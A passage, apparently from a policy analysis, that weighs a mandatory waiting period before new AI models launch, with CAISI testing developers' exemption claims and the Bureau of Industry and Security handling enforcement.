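| Defend decisions to refuse a model | Yes | No |

A fixed wait removes the three tasks for which the science is weakest and the stakes of each decision are highest. Deciding which updates must wait remains difficult because it requires a reliable capability test. CAISI could limit that work by presuming that every new model from a covered developer must wait, and testing only those for which the developer claims an exemption. Developers would then have a reason to supply good evidence for minor updates and little reason to apply for major advances.

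CAISI would also need a partner with legal powers, since it evaluates models and does not prosecute companies. Sexton notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, is in the same department. The bureau could handle investigations and penalties, with CAISI as its technical adviser. Neither agency could enforce a wait before research use on CAISI's present budget, because that would require people inside each laboratory all year. A wait before launch needs intensive checks only a few times for each model, so a small agency could start with that.
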